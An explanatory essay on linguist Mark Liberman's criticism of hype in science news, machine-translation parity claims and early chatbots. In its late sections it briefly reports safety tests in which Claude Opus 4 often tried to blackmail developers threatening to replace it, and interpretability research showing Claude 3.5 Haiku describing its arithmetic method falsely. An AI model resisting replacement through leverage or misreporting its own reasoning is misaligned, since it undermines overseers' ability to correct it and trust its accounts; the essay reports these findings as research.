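# Mark Liberman's critique of media hype about AI and language

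## Who is Mark Liberman, and what did he criticise in science news before AI?

Mark Liberman is an American linguist who studies the sounds of speech and the technology that processes them. He has also written about language for the general public for more than twenty years, mostly on Language Log, a group blog hosted by the University of Pennsylvania that he launched with the linguist Geoffrey Pullum in 2003. Much of his writing there criticises hype, meaning public claims by researchers, companies, press offices or reporters that are stronger than the evidence offered for them. He started with newspaper stories about scientific studies and later applied the same scrutiny to translation software and chatbots.

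According to Liberman's CV, the University of Pennsylvania's *Mark Liberman*, he earned his doctorate at MIT in 1975, spent the next fifteen years at AT&T Bell Laboratories, finishing as head of linguistics research, and moved to the university in 1990. Since 1992 he has directed the Linguistic Data Consortium, which collects recordings and texts and supplies them to researchers. According to *Mark Yoffe Liberman*, a page on the engineering history wiki ETHW, the consortium has sent more than 120,000 copies of over 2,000 databases, in 91 languages, to about 3,600 organisations.

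Engineers need such databases because most language technology, including machine translation (the translation of text or speech by computer), now learns from examples. The examples a system learns from are its training data. Its developers hold back other examples, the test set, to score it afterwards. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to answer users. People who supply test data for a living tend to ask exactly what a test measured, and Liberman was asking this about science journalism long before chatbots were in the news.

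### Science news as Bible stories

In 2006 the American neuropsychiatrist Louann Brizendine published *The Female Brain*, which claimed that a woman uses about 20,000 words a day and a man about 7,000. The Wilson Quarterly's *He Said, She Said* recounts that *Newsweek*, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, CBS, CNN and National Public Radio all repeated the numbers. Liberman criticised them at length. *New book by Liberman* (2007), an entry on another blog, reproduces his list of fifteen posts on Brizendine's book and eleven more on how its ideas spread through the media. In July 2007 the psychologist Matthias Mehl and his colleagues published measurements in *Science* that put both women and men at about 16,000 words a day, as *Words per day* (2007) noted on the day of publication.

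One of the eleven, "Bible Science Stories" (2 December 2006), contains the idea that Liberman has returned to most often since. He quoted its core in Language Log's *More on "vocal fry"* (2011). "Scientific studies", he argued, have taken the place of Bible stories. Most people want them to be morally instructive, and "it's only fundamentalists like me who worry about whether they're true." If he showed the producers of a news or comedy programme that they had been spreading falsehoods, he thought, they would tell him to lighten up because it's just a story, as an Episcopalian Sunday-school teacher would on hearing that DNA evidence rules out Noah's ark.

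Liberman explained the theory of incentives behind the joke under the 2011 post, when a reader blamed the stupidity of journalists. He replied that the real problem is incentives, not ignorance of science. He argued that media organisations care about truth to the extent that falsehood might damage their reputation or get them sued, and that in science reporting it seldom does either. Press officers, reporters and editors are therefore free to entertain, to confirm or upset stereotypes, and to teach moral lessons.

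This is also why he resists the word "lie". When Pullum accused journalists of lying about animal language, Liberman objected, in Language Log's *The moos you can moo* (2014), that writers lie only if they accept a duty to describe the world accurately, and that many people who write about science for the mass media plainly do not see their role that way. He had earlier borrowed the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of "bullshit", which means talk whose author does not care whether it is true.

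Editors' motives are much harder to check than a word count, and Liberman has not always described them the same way. In *They Just Don't Care*, a post about BBC science reporting, he first called the reporters and editors arrogant, lazy and not very smart. Then he allowed that they might be junior staff with a few minutes to rewrite each press release, in which case the managers were to blame. Because indifference and overwork can produce the same bad article, the articles he uses as evidence cannot show which was the cause.

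### How a brain scan became a warning about Twitter

To check a science story, Liberman finds the scientific paper, works out what the researchers measured, and compares that with the press release and headlines. He also redoes the calculations if the published data allow it. His Language Log post *Debasing the coinage of rational inquiry* (2009) shows every step.

On 14 April 2009, CNN ran the headline "Scientists warn of Twitter dangers". Other outlets reported that Twitter makes its users immoral, or that Facebook harms moral values. The research behind these stories was "Neural correlates of admiration and compassion", by Mary Helen Immordino-Yang, Antonio Damasio and two colleagues, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

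The researchers told thirteen people a set of stories based on real events. Some stories were meant to arouse admiration for virtue and some admiration for skill. Others were meant to arouse compassion for social pain or compassion for bodily injury. Later the participants lay in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. They saw a five-second reminder of each story, tried to feel the emotion as strongly as they could, and pressed a button to report its strength. The team expected the response to physical pain to rise and fade fastest. In the anterior insula, a region involved in sensing the state of one's own body, the averages came out like this:

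| Emotion | Seconds to peak | Duration in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion for physical pain | 7.07 | 7.21 |
| Compassion for social pain | 8.73 | 11.89 |
| Admiration for virtue | 9.81 | 8.79 |
| Admiration for skill | 10.60 | 7.76 |

The two kinds of compassion differed by 1.66 seconds in time to peak. The paper reported standard errors but no effect sizes, so Liberman estimated them himself. He assumed that each average came from 156 observations (thirteen people times twelve stories), calculated the standard deviations from the standard errors, and divided the differences by those deviations. He got 0.36, a modest effect, for the 1.66-second difference, and 0.71 for the largest difference in time to peak, which was between admiration for skill and compassion for physical pain.

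That recalculation depends on an uncertain assumption about how the researchers computed their standard errors. If they used the thirteen participants alone, the same arithmetic would give an effect size of about 1.25 instead of 0.36, and 1.25 is large by the usual conventions. Liberman flagged the assumption, but his verdict that the results were "frankly underwhelming" depends on it.

Liberman's main objection is that nobody in the experiment used Twitter or Facebook or watched television news. The reminders lasted five seconds so that the team could fit dozens of stories into one scanning session, not to imitate a news feed. The averages also don't fit the study's supposed moral very well. The researchers wrote the skill stories to have no virtuous implications, yet admiration for skill was the slowest of the four emotions to peak.

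Liberman traced the moral to a University of Southern California press release titled "Nobler Instincts Take Time". In it, the press officer Carl Marziali quoted Manuel Castells, a media scholar at the university, on the study's "extraordinary implications" for a digital communication environment. The website Science Daily reprinted the release under a new headline about rapid-fire media confusing your moral compass, and newspapers then picked up the story.

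The timing of the embargo helped. Under an embargo, a journal lets reporters prepare stories about a paper if they agree not to publish them before a set time. PNAS lifted its embargo about a week before it put the paper online on 20 April, so the stories ran while other scientists and the public had no paper to check them against. One critic, Ben Goldacre, did get a copy and published a rebuttal on 18 April.

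Two of the people Liberman had attacked replied in the comments. Castells wrote that he had never mentioned Twitter or morality, only some hypothetical consequences of violence on television. Marziali's reply, seven months later, was more damaging. He said that specialist science writers had produced responsible stories from his release, and that the alarmist ones came mostly from other reporters. The Facebook angle, he said, came from a different university's announcement in the same week. He added that his office would have sent the paper to any journalist who asked, but very few did. Most importantly, he quoted the paper itself as suggesting that the rapid, parallel flow of information in the digital age may disrupt emotions tied to morality.

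If that quotation is right, the speculation began with the scientists, and Liberman's post missed this. He had guessed that Marziali "pestered" Immordino-Yang for a usable quote, but admitted that he could not be sure. Marziali denied it. Liberman's comparison between the experiment and the headline still holds, but his account of who was to blame was guesswork, and some of it was probably unfair.

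### Selfish books, creaky voices and cows

In August 2013, newspapers reported that two centuries of books prove people have grown more selfish. The psychologist Patricia Greenfield had used Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often words occur in scanned books, to track pairs such as "obliged" and "choose", or "give" and "get", from 1800 to 2000. She interpreted the results as a shift from duty in rural life to individualism in cities.

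Liberman checked the words in context for the Language Log post *The culturomic psychology of urbanization* (2013). In a sample of American texts from the 1840s and 1850s, about a quarter of the uses of "obliged" concerned physical circumstances, such as sailors who had to throw their water overboard in a gale. "Get" increasingly appears in phrases like "get married" and "get sick", which don't refer to acquiring things. When he picked other words, he found the opposite trend. "Requirement", "donate" and "contribution" have become more common, while "chosen", "possess" and "acquire" have become less common.

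He chose those words to make a point, so they are no better a measure of culture than Greenfield's, but they show that the answer depends on which words are chosen. He added that her theory might still be right. He also mislabelled an axis on his own graphs and admitted the mistake when readers noticed.

Language Log's *Science bible stories, take 27* (2013) discussed the coverage. Four people had talked about the study on *CBS This Morning* without naming its author, and Liberman suspected that none of them had read more than a press release. Reporters turned "individualistic" into "selfish", but Greenfield, the researcher, had supplied part of the overstatement herself. She asserted that her research "shows" a two-century shift in how people function psychologically in *Psychological Adaptation to Urbanization, Technology Reflected In Word Usage Over Last Two Centuries*, a press release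 from the Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal.

The "vocal fry" story of 2011 had a simpler flaw, which was that it reported a change the study could not show. Vocal fry is the low, irregular creak that many speakers produce at the ends of sentences. Lesley Wolk and two colleagues recorded 34 female students and found it in about two-thirds of them. *Science*'s news site reported that the creak was "creeping into" American speech, and other outlets called it a fad among young women. But the recordings all came from a single period, and Wolk's team had not published a comparison with earlier speakers or with men.

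For Language Log's *Vocal fry* (2011), Liberman opened a collection of recordings from 1986 and heard clear fry in the first woman he listened to, who was born in 1957. Among the men, he first heard it in the fourth. This shows that fry was not new, but not whether it had become more common, because he did not count how often it occurred. He called his check a "tiny bit of evidence". In Language Log's *Real fry* (2014), he added that Wolk's team had not released their recordings, so he could not tell whether he and they meant the same thing by the term.

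Liberman's most ridiculous example came from the BBC, which reported in 2006 that cows moo in regional accents. According to Liberman (2006), a public relations firm working for a cheese company had suggested the idea to a professor, who politely said no and added a few learned remarks. The BBC presented the resulting press release as science, and the professor protested that he had never made the claim.

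Three years later, the BBC and several British newspapers announced the "oldest English words", together with a phrasebook for time travellers. In Language Log's *Imperial BS flows* (2009), Liberman at first hoped that reporters had misquoted Mark Pagel, a biologist whose research on language change he respected. But he then found some of the silliest passages in the University of Reading's own press release and heard Pagel repeat and extend them in interviews, so he reluctantly blamed Pagel.

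### A reporter's defence

Nicholas Wade, a science reporter for *The New York Times*, bluntly answered this kind of criticism in 2009. The neuroscientist Mark Blumberg had complained to him about reporters calling FOXP2 a "speech gene". Blumberg argued that such star genes were likely to disappoint, and that reporters who promote them waste a chance to explain how complex behaviour develops. Wade replied that newspaper readers have "special dietary needs" and cannot digest academic fare. He said that educating them was Blumberg's job and that "the business of newspapers is news".

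In his 2009 Language Log post *The business of newspapers is news*, Liberman described a finding that he believed no newspaper had covered. Munafò and colleagues had looked at 81 studies linking genes to psychiatric conditions and found that those in more prestigious journals were more likely to overestimate the link. Reporters who follow these journals are therefore more likely to cover results that shrink in later studies.

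Liberman was more generous in the comments. He wrote that journalists have the nearly impossible task of being brief, true, clear and interesting all at once, and that scientists tell simplified stories too. A good simplification is a fiction that leads towards the truth. Wade could have defended "gene for X" on that ground, and then he and Blumberg would have had a normal disagreement about whether this fiction does so. Liberman complained that Wade declined to have that argument.

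This seems to me the better version of his case, because he concedes that accuracy involves a trade-off and asks only that someone defend the choice made. Later research on FOXP2 favours caution but does not settle the dispute. Fisher (2019), in *Human genetics*, confirms that mutations in the gene cause a speech and language disorder, but reports that a new analysis of human genomes found no sign of recent adaptive evolution in the gene.

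### Where the exaggeration starts

Liberman's cases are ones that he or his readers noticed, usually because they were very bad, so they cannot show how often exaggeration starts in a press office rather than a newsroom. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) studied this systematically in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original papers and the 668 news stories that followed.

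Forty per cent of the releases gave more direct advice than the paper did, a third exaggerated causal claims, and 36% overstated what animal results meant for humans. News stories tended to match the releases. When a release exaggerated the advice, 58% of the stories did too, compared with 17% when it did not. The figures were 81% and 18% for causal claims, and 86% and 10% for applying animal results to humans.

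Liberman quoted these numbers in his 2014 post as support, and on the whole they do support him. They fit less well with his 2009 rule of thumb that when it is unclear who garbled a finding, one should blame the journalist. They are also correlations, and a finding that tempts a press officer to exaggerate may tempt a reporter just as much, with or without the release. Reporters do exaggerate unaided, as the lower figures show. The 2014 post was about such a case, in which British papers announced that cows call each other by name, though the word "name" appeared in neither the scientific article nor the press release.

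Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison on British university research from 2014 and 2015 in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*. They again found that exaggeration was more common in news stories when the press releases were also exaggerated. These findings all concern health research, so they apply to stories about creaky voices or selfish novels only by analogy.

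One result conflicts with Liberman's account of motives. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) noted in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* that scientists approve their universities' releases, and that the exaggerated ones in the earlier study had not attracted more coverage. If hype does not attract attention, the incentive Liberman describes may be partly a mistaken belief that it does.

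Exaggeration may also be easier to reduce than Liberman supposed. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that overstated causal claims in press releases became less common after the 2014 study came out. In 2009 Liberman had written that only fear for their reputation restrained the media, and that experts should give offenders in their own fields as hard a time as possible. The drop fits his view, though a before-and-after comparison cannot establish that the criticism caused it.

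## How did he judge claims that machines translate as well as people?

Liberman was an insider in machine translation, so he was better at checking companies' claims about translation than newspapers' claims about brain scans. Being an insider also made him less critical, and he wasn't critical enough in 2018.

### A demonstration in Tianjin

In late 2012 Rick Rashid, the head of Microsoft Research, gave a talk in Tianjin, China, in which a computer turned his spoken English into spoken Mandarin, in something like his own voice. Rashid announced a "promising new breakthrough". In the Language Log post *Speech-to-speech translation*, Liberman called it "less of a breakthrough than an evolutionary step". The system chained together speech recognition, machine translation, and speech synthesis, three technologies that engineers had gradually improved over decades.

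He had seen the same combination used for publicity before. In 1986 money from the privatisation of the Japanese telephone company NTT paid for a new research institute, ATR, built around an "Interpreting Telephony Laboratory". None of the three technologies could yet cope with unrestricted conversation, so Liberman regarded the translating telephone as "basically a public-relations device" for speech research that was already under way. The laboratory ran for its planned seven years and produced no practical interpreter, but it did produce useful research, including some on the kind of speech synthesis that Microsoft used in Tianjin. Other groups copied the idea. Liberman's own group at Bell Labs began a system for conversations between English and Spanish speakers at the 1992 Expo in Seville, which colleagues finished after he left. He says these systems were only meant to show what the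 technology could do in principle.

So he was speaking from experience when he warned readers not to take demos at face value. Most of them, he wrote, are "scripted and rehearsed exercises", for which the developers prepare the person giving the demo as carefully as the software. He did not mean this as a criticism of Rashid. In the comments, Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese who also writes for Language Log, suspected some rehearsal. Another reader reported that the Chinese text on the screen had far more errors before the synthetic voice started than afterwards. That may be a sign of rehearsal, but it doesn't prove what Rashid had practised.

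Mair also asked what Rashid meant by saying that the algorithms were "patterned after human brain behavior", which newspapers had reported as software that works like a brain. Liberman traced the phrase to neural networks, which are programs made of many simple numerical units with adjustable connections. He doubted that anything known about human brains matched these particular learning algorithms, and said the phrase was "maybe not the most accurate way to put it".

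Then he looked up what the networks had achieved. In a test on spoken business searches, they had raised the share of sentences recognised correctly from 63.8% to 69.6%, removing about a sixth of the errors. The test measured speech recognition and involved no translation. Liberman explained that speech researchers celebrate a gain of two points, though outsiders who expect something qualitatively new may be less impressed.

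His warning about demos has held up better than his use of the word "evolutionary". He discussed the neural networks only in an update to the post, as the source of one large improvement. They soon became the dominant method in translation as well, and Toral, Castilho and colleagues wrote in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) that the networks had revolutionised the field.

### The common task method

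Liberman's alternative to the demo is the common task method, in which many groups work on the same data and a neutral body scores them on the same withheld test. He told its history in a 2015 talk in Paris, with slides titled *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*.

In 1966 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that built the first transistor, chaired a committee that found machine translation poor and advised the US government to spend its money "hardheadedly". Funders took this as advice to stop funding machine translation, and they did. Three years later Pierce published a letter about speech recognition, comparing the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor," he wrote. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned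 anything definite from the failures.

In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, an official on loan to the US defence research agency DARPA, designed a programme to answer Pierce. The organisers first published the scoring software, a set of training data and a detailed definition of the task. The US standards institute, now called NIST, ran periodic public evaluations using test data that had been held back. Participants had to explain their methods to one another when the results came out.

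Many researchers hated the tests, and some said it was like being back in first grade. But sponsors could now see whether they were paying for progress. Because the scoring was automatic, researchers who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour. Groups with no funding joined in anyway to share the methods and results. Liberman contrasts a 1983 conference, where none of the 34 presentations used a published data set or a formal measure, with one in 2010, where all 274 used published data and evaluation methods.

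He makes the same case to scientists in other fields. He wrote his Language Log post *Reliability* after a workshop on why so many published findings fail to replicate. In it, he argued that the main problems are cultural, not statistical, and that projects that share data still tend to neglect agreed measures of success.

Liberman has a stake in this method because his consortium supplies the data it needs, but his argument for it is still good. A common task stops a laboratory from choosing its own examples and grading its own work. It cannot guarantee that the test measures what people will later take it to measure, which was the central issue in the dispute over human parity.

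### Why Google Translate wrote poetry

Google switched its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and the following April Liberman began posting what happened when people typed nonsense into it. New Savanna's *Google Translate and the Wondrous Limits of Deep Learning (AI)* (2017) reproduces his first example, a repeated pair of Japanese characters. One pair came out as "Us", two as "Chasus" and three as "Chasuau". With more repetitions the output turned into English phrases such as "The sky chase supernatural", and eventually "It is a photograph of the photograph taken by a photograph".

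When Geoffrey Pullum pressed him to explain, Liberman offered what he called a sketch in Language Log's *Electric sheep*. Google's system had two main parts. The encoder broke the input into short fragments of words and converted them into lists of numbers. The decoder then produced the translation one fragment at a time, based on the encoded input and the fragments it had already produced. Both parts were recurrent, meaning the network carried its internal state forward from each step to the next.

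Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, describe the general design in mathematical terms. If x is the source sentence and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the successive words of the translation, the system models

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Training adjusts the network to make the human translations in its examples as probable as possible. The probability of each word after the first depends on the earlier output as well as on the source sentence, so an early mistake can cause errors in the rest of the translation.

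Repeated syllables are very unlike anything in the training data, and they give the decoder very little information. It still has to produce output, and it has learned how English sentences usually continue. Liberman compared this to an experiment by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who trained a similar network on Shakespeare and got meaningless speeches that scan like Shakespeare. Google's system, he wrote, could likewise turn meaningless input into "hallucinations" that resemble its training data. He used the word more than five years before ChatGPT made it famous.

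A reader called dfan suggested that the system was producing the most probable translation it could find, however improbable. Liberman replied that probability was "not really an applicable concept", because people no longer claimed that modern networks calculated it. The equation above shows that dfan was closer to the truth. Liberman also thought that a filter for very unlikely input would stop most of the amusing failures, but that it would be unwise to bet against similar ones on more normal text. This warning was better supported than his claim about probability, because a list of country names had already caused such a failure.

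Pullum was much harsher, calling the system an "engineering abortion" that should frighten any rational person. He said he wouldn't want to be in a parking lot with a self-driving car built by the same people. Liberman answered that, from what he understood of self-driving cars, "manic episodes are unlikely". He agreed only that such behaviour was worth wondering about as similar algorithms moved into more serious uses. Another reader objected that Pullum was treating two technologies as equivalent because he understood neither, which seems fair.

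### Human parity and the rabbit

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its researchers had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Human parity is the claim that people rate a system's output as highly as a professional translator's on a stated test. Liberman discussed Microsoft's paper that November in Language Log's *"Human parity" in machine translation*. He began with a passage from a French crime novel, Yasmina Khadra's *Le Dingue au bistouri*, in which the narrator says, "Il y a quatre choses que je déteste" (there are four things I hate), and starts to list them. Liberman had run the passage through Google Translate for his Paris talk and now ran it again. A reader, Zerbie Hynson, added a translation from a rival service, DeepL.

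| French | Meaning | Google, 2015 | Google, 2018 | DeepL, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qu'on boive dans mon verre | that somebody drinks from my glass | we drink in my glass | that we drink in my glass | Let's drink from my drink |
| qu'on se mouche dans un restaurant | that somebody blows their nose in a restaurant | we will fly in a restaurant | we fly in a restaurant | blow your nose in a restaurant |
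| qu'on me pose un lapin | that somebody stands me up | I get asked a rabbit | let me have a rabbit | stand me up |

Liberman drew three lessons from the mistakes. The systems often chose the wrong meaning for the French pronoun *on*, which can mean "somebody", "you", "we" or "they". *Poser un lapin*, literally "to put down a rabbit", is a common idiom, but apparently not common enough in the translated texts the systems learned from. The systems also lacked common sense. He added more examples from recent novels. In one, a woman called Camille gets a text message from her lover, and Google's translation referred to her as a man, even when Liberman changed her name to Marie.

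A reader called ktschwarz tested this last point with ten male names and fifteen female ones. All three services used "his" for every male name. For the female names, DeepL used "her" every time except for Victoire, while Google used it only for Sarah. The same reader explained that the list of hates came out oddly because the services translated each sentence separately, without using the rest of the list as context for the second item.

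These examples are weak evidence about Microsoft's paper. Liberman admits that he went looking for the Khadra passage because he needed some failures for his talk. He was also testing public translation services on French fiction, whereas the paper described an unreleased system for Chinese news. He knew this, and used the novels to show how far the result might be from what readers would take "human parity" to mean. He called the paper "credible and impressive", but noted that Microsoft had trained the system on 18 million carefully screened pairs of sentences and tested it on withheld examples "from the same sources". He predicted that the system would need substantial new training to translate novels, contracts or conversation.

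Liberman had the data slightly wrong. According to Hassan and colleagues, most of the standard training sentence pairs came from United Nations documents and a general Chinese–English collection, and the best systems also used tens of millions of extra pairs from sources that included film subtitles and the web. The test consisted of news stories, so the system had already handled a bigger difference between training and test material than he thought. His broader caveat was sound, but the researchers had made it themselves when they declined to claim that the result would hold for other languages or kinds of text.

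Liberman accepted the human ratings, which were the weak point. Bilingual crowd workers saw one translated sentence at a time beside the Chinese and rated on a slider from 0 to 100 how accurately it conveyed the meaning. The top-ranked system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5, against 54.1 for Google's public service. Microsoft defined parity as no statistically significant difference, but raters may also find no difference because the test makes it hard to see. Another reader, Tommi Nieminen, pointed out that professionals scoring below 70 out of 100 should have raised suspicions. He linked to two studies from that August, more than two months before Liberman's post.

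Toral and colleagues had found that half of the 2,001 test sentences had been written in English and translated into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual researchers to rank Microsoft's translation, the human one and Google's for 503 sentences, with the neighbouring sentences in view, and collected 6,675 pairwise judgements. On text originally in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. On text originally in English, Microsoft's scored slightly higher, by a margin that could be due to chance. When they reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings for the Chinese originals alone, the human translation also scored higher.

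In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested the effect of context. They had professional translators choose between human and machine translations of articles written in Chinese, and used no other articles. When the translators judged which version gave the meaning better in single sentences, they preferred the human one in 86 of 189 choices, leaving out ties, which is not a significant preference either way. For whole articles they preferred it in 104 of 178, or 58%, which is significant. One article about a phone app shows why. The human translator always called the app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine gave it three different names, and a rater who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice that.

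Members of both teams then collaborated on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They checked 150 sentences and found at least one error in 81 of the human translations and 118 of the machine translations. One bilingual team member counted the errors, without knowing which translations were human, and all this work covers one pair of languages and one kind of text. But the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose test set Microsoft had used, provided some independent support. In 2018 its raters preferred a machine's Czech translations to a human translator's. In 2019 the conference used only texts originally written in the source language and let raters see the whole document, and they preferred the human translations to the same system's.

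So Liberman conceded more than the paper's evidence supported. He asked what kind of text the system had translated, but not who had judged the translations or what the judges could see, as he normally would of a psychology experiment. In Microsoft's defence, its researchers had followed the accepted procedure, the common task method. It produced a misleading test, but it also led them to release the data that critics needed to find the flaws and correct the test.

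### Translation since then

The conference, known as WMT, has since widened its competition. According to WMT (2026), the main task, formerly the news task, now tests systems across many languages, domains and genres, with people as judges. *REBEAL* (2026) uses errors that human annotators marked in WMT campaigns to rank the reference, the human translation that serves as an answer key, among the competing systems. It concludes that the reference is no longer the best translation.

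This is much stronger evidence than Microsoft had in 2018, though some of the old problems remain. In the 2022 data for English to German and Chinese to English, only one person rated each passage, and nobody rated the Chinese–English reference. The references can also be bad. Toral and colleagues found such clumsy English in Microsoft's human translations that they suspected inexperienced translators or lightly corrected machine output. Beating a reference therefore shows only that a system did better than the translators the organisers hired.

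Even so, progress since 2018 has made most of Liberman's doubts out of date. He expected each new kind of text to need substantial new training, but general-purpose LLMs now compete with dedicated translation systems, and the same model can translate news, conversation or a novel. LLMs learn from vast amounts of ordinary French as well as from translations, so an idiom no longer has to be common in bilingual text for them to learn it. DeepL's translation of the rabbit idiom shows that his doubt about idioms was already questionable the day he raised it. Progress on pronouns is less certain. An LLM can read a whole chapter at once and learn from an earlier page that Camille is a woman. This removes the obstacle ktschwarz identified, but the model may still get her pronouns wrong.

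Better translation has also created a problem for the method Liberman recommends. Many automatic scores measure how closely a translation matches a reference translation, and *REBEAL* concludes that these scores don't show when systems have surpassed the reference. A system can even score lower because its translation is better than the reference. The hourly self-testing that Liberman credits with so much of the field's progress depends on references that are better than the systems' translations.

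These rankings are weaker evidence about novels. A translation that a conference commissions for a test is easier to match than a published literary one, and a good overall score can hide weak results on fiction. In a fair test of Liberman's French examples, professional translators would compare whole chapters of a machine's version with the published English, without knowing which was which.

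## What did he make of ChatGPT and of claims that chatbots understand?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a week, the *New York Post* reported that it could eliminate Google in two years, and *The Atlantic* declared the college essay dead. That December, in *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* on Language Log, Liberman set these predictions beside news that companies were cutting research on voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which they had come to see as failures. If computers could suddenly converse, it was odd that the voice assistants people already owned could not.

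### Why ChatGPT could not rescue Alexa

For an explanation Liberman turned to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of LLMs, who had published five guesses a week before ChatGPT came out. Liberman called them "sensible (and plausible)". They were:

1. LLMs are unreliable, and people stop using an assistant that often gets things wrong.
2. Nobody knows how to stop LLMs completely from insulting users, giving bad advice or making things up.
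3. Amazon does not want the lawsuits and the damage to its name that such output could bring.
4. Alexa has to do things in the world. If it could converse freely, people would expect far more of it than it can do, such as washing the dishes.
5. LLMs produce words, not actions. Somebody would have to build another system to turn their sentences into commands, and nobody knew how to do that reliably.

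The claim about actions has held up worst. Within a day, a reader called GH pointed out that ChatGPT could already write computer code, so one could run the code instead of displaying it. The tool-using agents of 2025 and 2026 work much like this. Developers describe the available commands to the model, such as searching files or switching on a light, and train it to write a command in a fixed format when one would help. An ordinary program runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. Marcus was right that another program is needed to turn the model's words into actions, but engineers soon learned to build it.

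Competition pushed companies to release chatbots despite their fear of lawsuits. Liberman's post links to a report that Google would not launch a rival to ChatGPT because of "reputational risk", but it released one within months. In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, an LLM-based version of its assistant. Marcus had thought that a product reliable enough for millions of homes was still a long way off, but Amazon was ready to try after 27 months. Another reader, astrange, thought Marcus had missed the main obstacle, which was that LLMs cost too much to run for a free service.

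Marcus's worries about reliability and control have held up better. Agents now complete long tasks that no LLM of 2022 could have attempted, but they still make mistakes, and nobody can guarantee that they will always behave well. In *AI links June 2025* (2025), Liberman quoted a news report about safety tests of Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model frequently tried to blackmail developers who threatened to replace it.

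### Ducks, lions and ticks

Liberman also tried ChatGPT, which he could compare with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Six months earlier, he had given a talk about generic statements, such as "ducks lay eggs", which people accept as true although male ducks never lay any. He thought such statements would cause particular trouble for researchers who hoped to turn large collections of text into an understanding of the world. Language Log's *Conversations with GPT-3* (2022) illustrates this with two exchanges. GPT-3 gave the right answer about roosters, which don't lay eggs, and the wrong one about male ducks. It correctly answered that only female lions give birth, but repeated its mistake when Liberman brought up male ducks again. He called the result "an interesting combination of success and failure".

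ChatGPT's answer to the duck question specified that the females lay the eggs. It also gave sensible answers about lions, and about whether ticks carry Lyme disease (yes) and whether all ticks do (no). Liberman wrote that it did "much better than GPT-3 in the cases where I've checked". He needed the qualification because he showed only four answers and never repeated the question about male ducks. In the same post he reproduced a mistake that the website Mashable had found. Asked what colour to paint the uniforms of the Royal Marines in the Napoleonic Wars, ChatGPT recommended dark blue, but the marines wore red coats.

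### Is there a model of meaning inside?

In the comments, a reader, Philip Taylor, said he would have expected an LLM to have an internal model of the meaning of the sentence it was about to produce, which software could pass on to a robot. Liberman replied, "You would have been wrong." He described these systems as very large networks of matrix products with simple non-linear functions in between. He said they depend on patterns of words that occur together, and that "no explicit 'semantic' model is involved".

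This correctly describes how engineers build an LLM. Like Google Translate, the program works on lists of numbers that stand for fragments of words. It multiplies them by tables of adjustable weights, applies a simple function to the results, and repeats this through many layers. Nobody writes in a rule that Dallas is in Texas. But the description doesn't settle what the weights contain after training. When Taylor asked about an internal model, Liberman ruled out an explicit one.

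In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completed with "Austin". They found a group of internal features between the input and the answer that stood for Texas, a word that appeared in neither. When they replaced these with the features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". The model had therefore worked out an intermediate fact and used it. Doing so is a large part of what Taylor meant by a model of meaning, even if the network learned to do it from patterns of words.

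The same research shows that a chatbot's account of how it thinks can be wrong. According to *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience*, a forum post, the researchers asked Haiku how it had added two numbers, and it described the method children learn at school. Internally, it had used a different method, in which one pathway estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. So the model had a real procedure for addition but gave a false account of it. The researchers reported that their tools gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so nobody yet knows how much of an LLM's output depends on representations as tidy as the one for Texas. Still, Liberman's reply to Taylor now looks misleading.

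### Bing's breakdowns and Zellig Harris

In February 2023 Microsoft added a version of the same technology to its search engine, Bing, and users began posting conversations in which the chatbot seemed to have emotional breakdowns. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* published a long one, with a headline quoting the chatbot's statement that it wanted to be alive. In Language Log's *Bing gets weird* (2023), Liberman asked where the training data came from. He wrote that such systems "just spin out word sequences that their training estimates to be probable".

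He quoted OpenAI's description of how it had trained ChatGPT. First, human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate these conversations. Then the trainers ranked alternative replies from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second network that predicts which replies people will prefer, and adjusted ChatGPT to score well on it. Liberman concluded that many low-paid trainers had apparently generated enough sad material to fuel the breakdowns.

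That was not a very good guess. OpenAI's description doesn't suggest that the trainers wrote unhappy conversations, and it covers ChatGPT, not the version that Microsoft had modified. The web pages and books on which such models first train contain plenty of melodrama about lovesick machines. Liberman was right to look for the source of the behaviour in the training, but he had no evidence that it came from the trainers' conversations.

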